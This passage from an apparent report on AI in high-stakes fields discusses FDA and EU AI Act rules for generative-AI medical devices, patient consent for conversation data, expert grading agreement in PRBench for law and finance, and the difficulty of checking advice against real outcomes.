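FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), risk would depend on how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the underlying model. FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger.

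Other ideas in the discussion paper resemble Abou Mrad and colleagues' proposals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that manufacturers would choose their rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. They might then confirm the results with real patient inputs, actors playing patients or a prospective study, depending on the risk. But the discussion paper does not specify what evidence a change selected by an AI judge would need.

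Many health products fall outside this system. The discussion paper does not settle which language-model functions count as devices. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added personalised wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said it did not need FDA review first. The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. A product's legal category is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. For example, someone can send the same message about a baby's fever to a general chatbot or an authorised device.

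The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Medical software is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk if its provider does not intend it for medical use, but the provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act has no separate rule for a judge used only in training.

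### Permission to use patients' conversations

Human ratings are most useful when they cover real conversations, but the people in those conversations came for help, not to take part in research. Under the December 2024 guidance, manufacturers should state whether their data collection follows the applicable rules protecting human subjects, including federal regulations on informed consent and ethics review.

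Google followed a fairly careful process for its Fitbit chatbot, a wellness product. Winslow and colleagues report that users opted in to an experimental programme and consented in the app after reading about the feature's limits. Google removed identifying details from the logs and told users that the feature did not provide medical advice.

A clinical team would need to ask patients for consent to each use of their conversations, because someone who agrees to try a chatbot has not necessarily agreed to let clinicians read the conversation or a company train on it. Removing names may not hide the identity of a patient who mentions a rare disease and a small town. The team should also explain that if a patient withdraws, it can delete the conversation and leave the rating out of the next correction, but it can't easily remove their effect on a model it has already trained.

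Consent also affects calibration, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Google's volunteers were American adults with a paid Fitbit subscription and an Android phone. A correction fitted to their conversations might not work for older or poorer patients, even if every rating were accurate. The team should record how many people in each group decline. Clinicians can write or act out some of the missing conversations, but they may not describe symptoms the way patients do.

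### Law and finance

Errors are also serious and experts scarce in law and finance, but experts in these fields seem to agree more when applying detailed rubrics. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. The legal contributors had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a CFA (a professional qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. A second expert reviewed each question. Other experts later judged 93.9% of the criteria to be accurate and relevant.

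Two experts also graded AI answers to 101 of the questions. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, compared with 0.32 for the Rwandan clinicians and about 0.38 for HealthBench's physicians. GPT-4.1's average agreement with the two experts was slightly higher than their agreement with each other, at 0.605, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. The narrow, self-contained criteria probably explain some of the difference from the Rwandan results. The result is encouraging for using AI judges in these fields, but it does not show where the judges make errors.

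PRBench's weights run from −10 to +10, and the experts chose a severity level before choosing a number. A weight of 8 or more marks a criterion that an answer must meet to succeed. But the score is a sum, so an answer can miss such a criterion and make up the points elsewhere. A team could instead give a zero to any answer that misses one, but it should first check whether each criterion justifies that. For example, in a sample question about a bank's liquidity, one 10-point criterion requires at least three numerical warning signs, and an answer with two good ones would not deserve a zero.

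The right answer also depends on where the user is. The questions cover 114 countries and dependencies, an average of fewer than ten each. A correction fitted mainly to American law could look accurate overall but be wrong about employment law in Kenya, just as one fitted to English could fail in Kinyarwanda.

The biggest difference is in what can eventually settle a disagreement. Some medical predictions can be checked against recorded outcomes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients, which included deaths and complications. Some of PRBench's legal questions ask how likely an appeal is to succeed or how large the damages might be. A court may not answer for years, by which time the company will have replaced the model several times. If the parties settle, nobody learns what the court would have decided. Even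 a ruling shows only what happened under the strategy the client chose.

Financial results can arrive quickly but depend heavily on luck. If a strategy beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 96 years of results to distinguish that advantage from chance. Adding more clients using the same strategy would not help much, because the same market moves would affect them all. A reward based on last year's returns would mostly teach the policy to copy whatever happened to do well.

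Training in these fields therefore has to rely on experts to judge whether the advice was sound given what anyone could have known at the time. Later outcomes can still provide a slow check on forecasts. If a model gives each of 100 cases a 70% chance of success and its forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 should succeed, with a margin of error of 9. This check would expose serious overconfidence but not show which of two pieces of advice was better.
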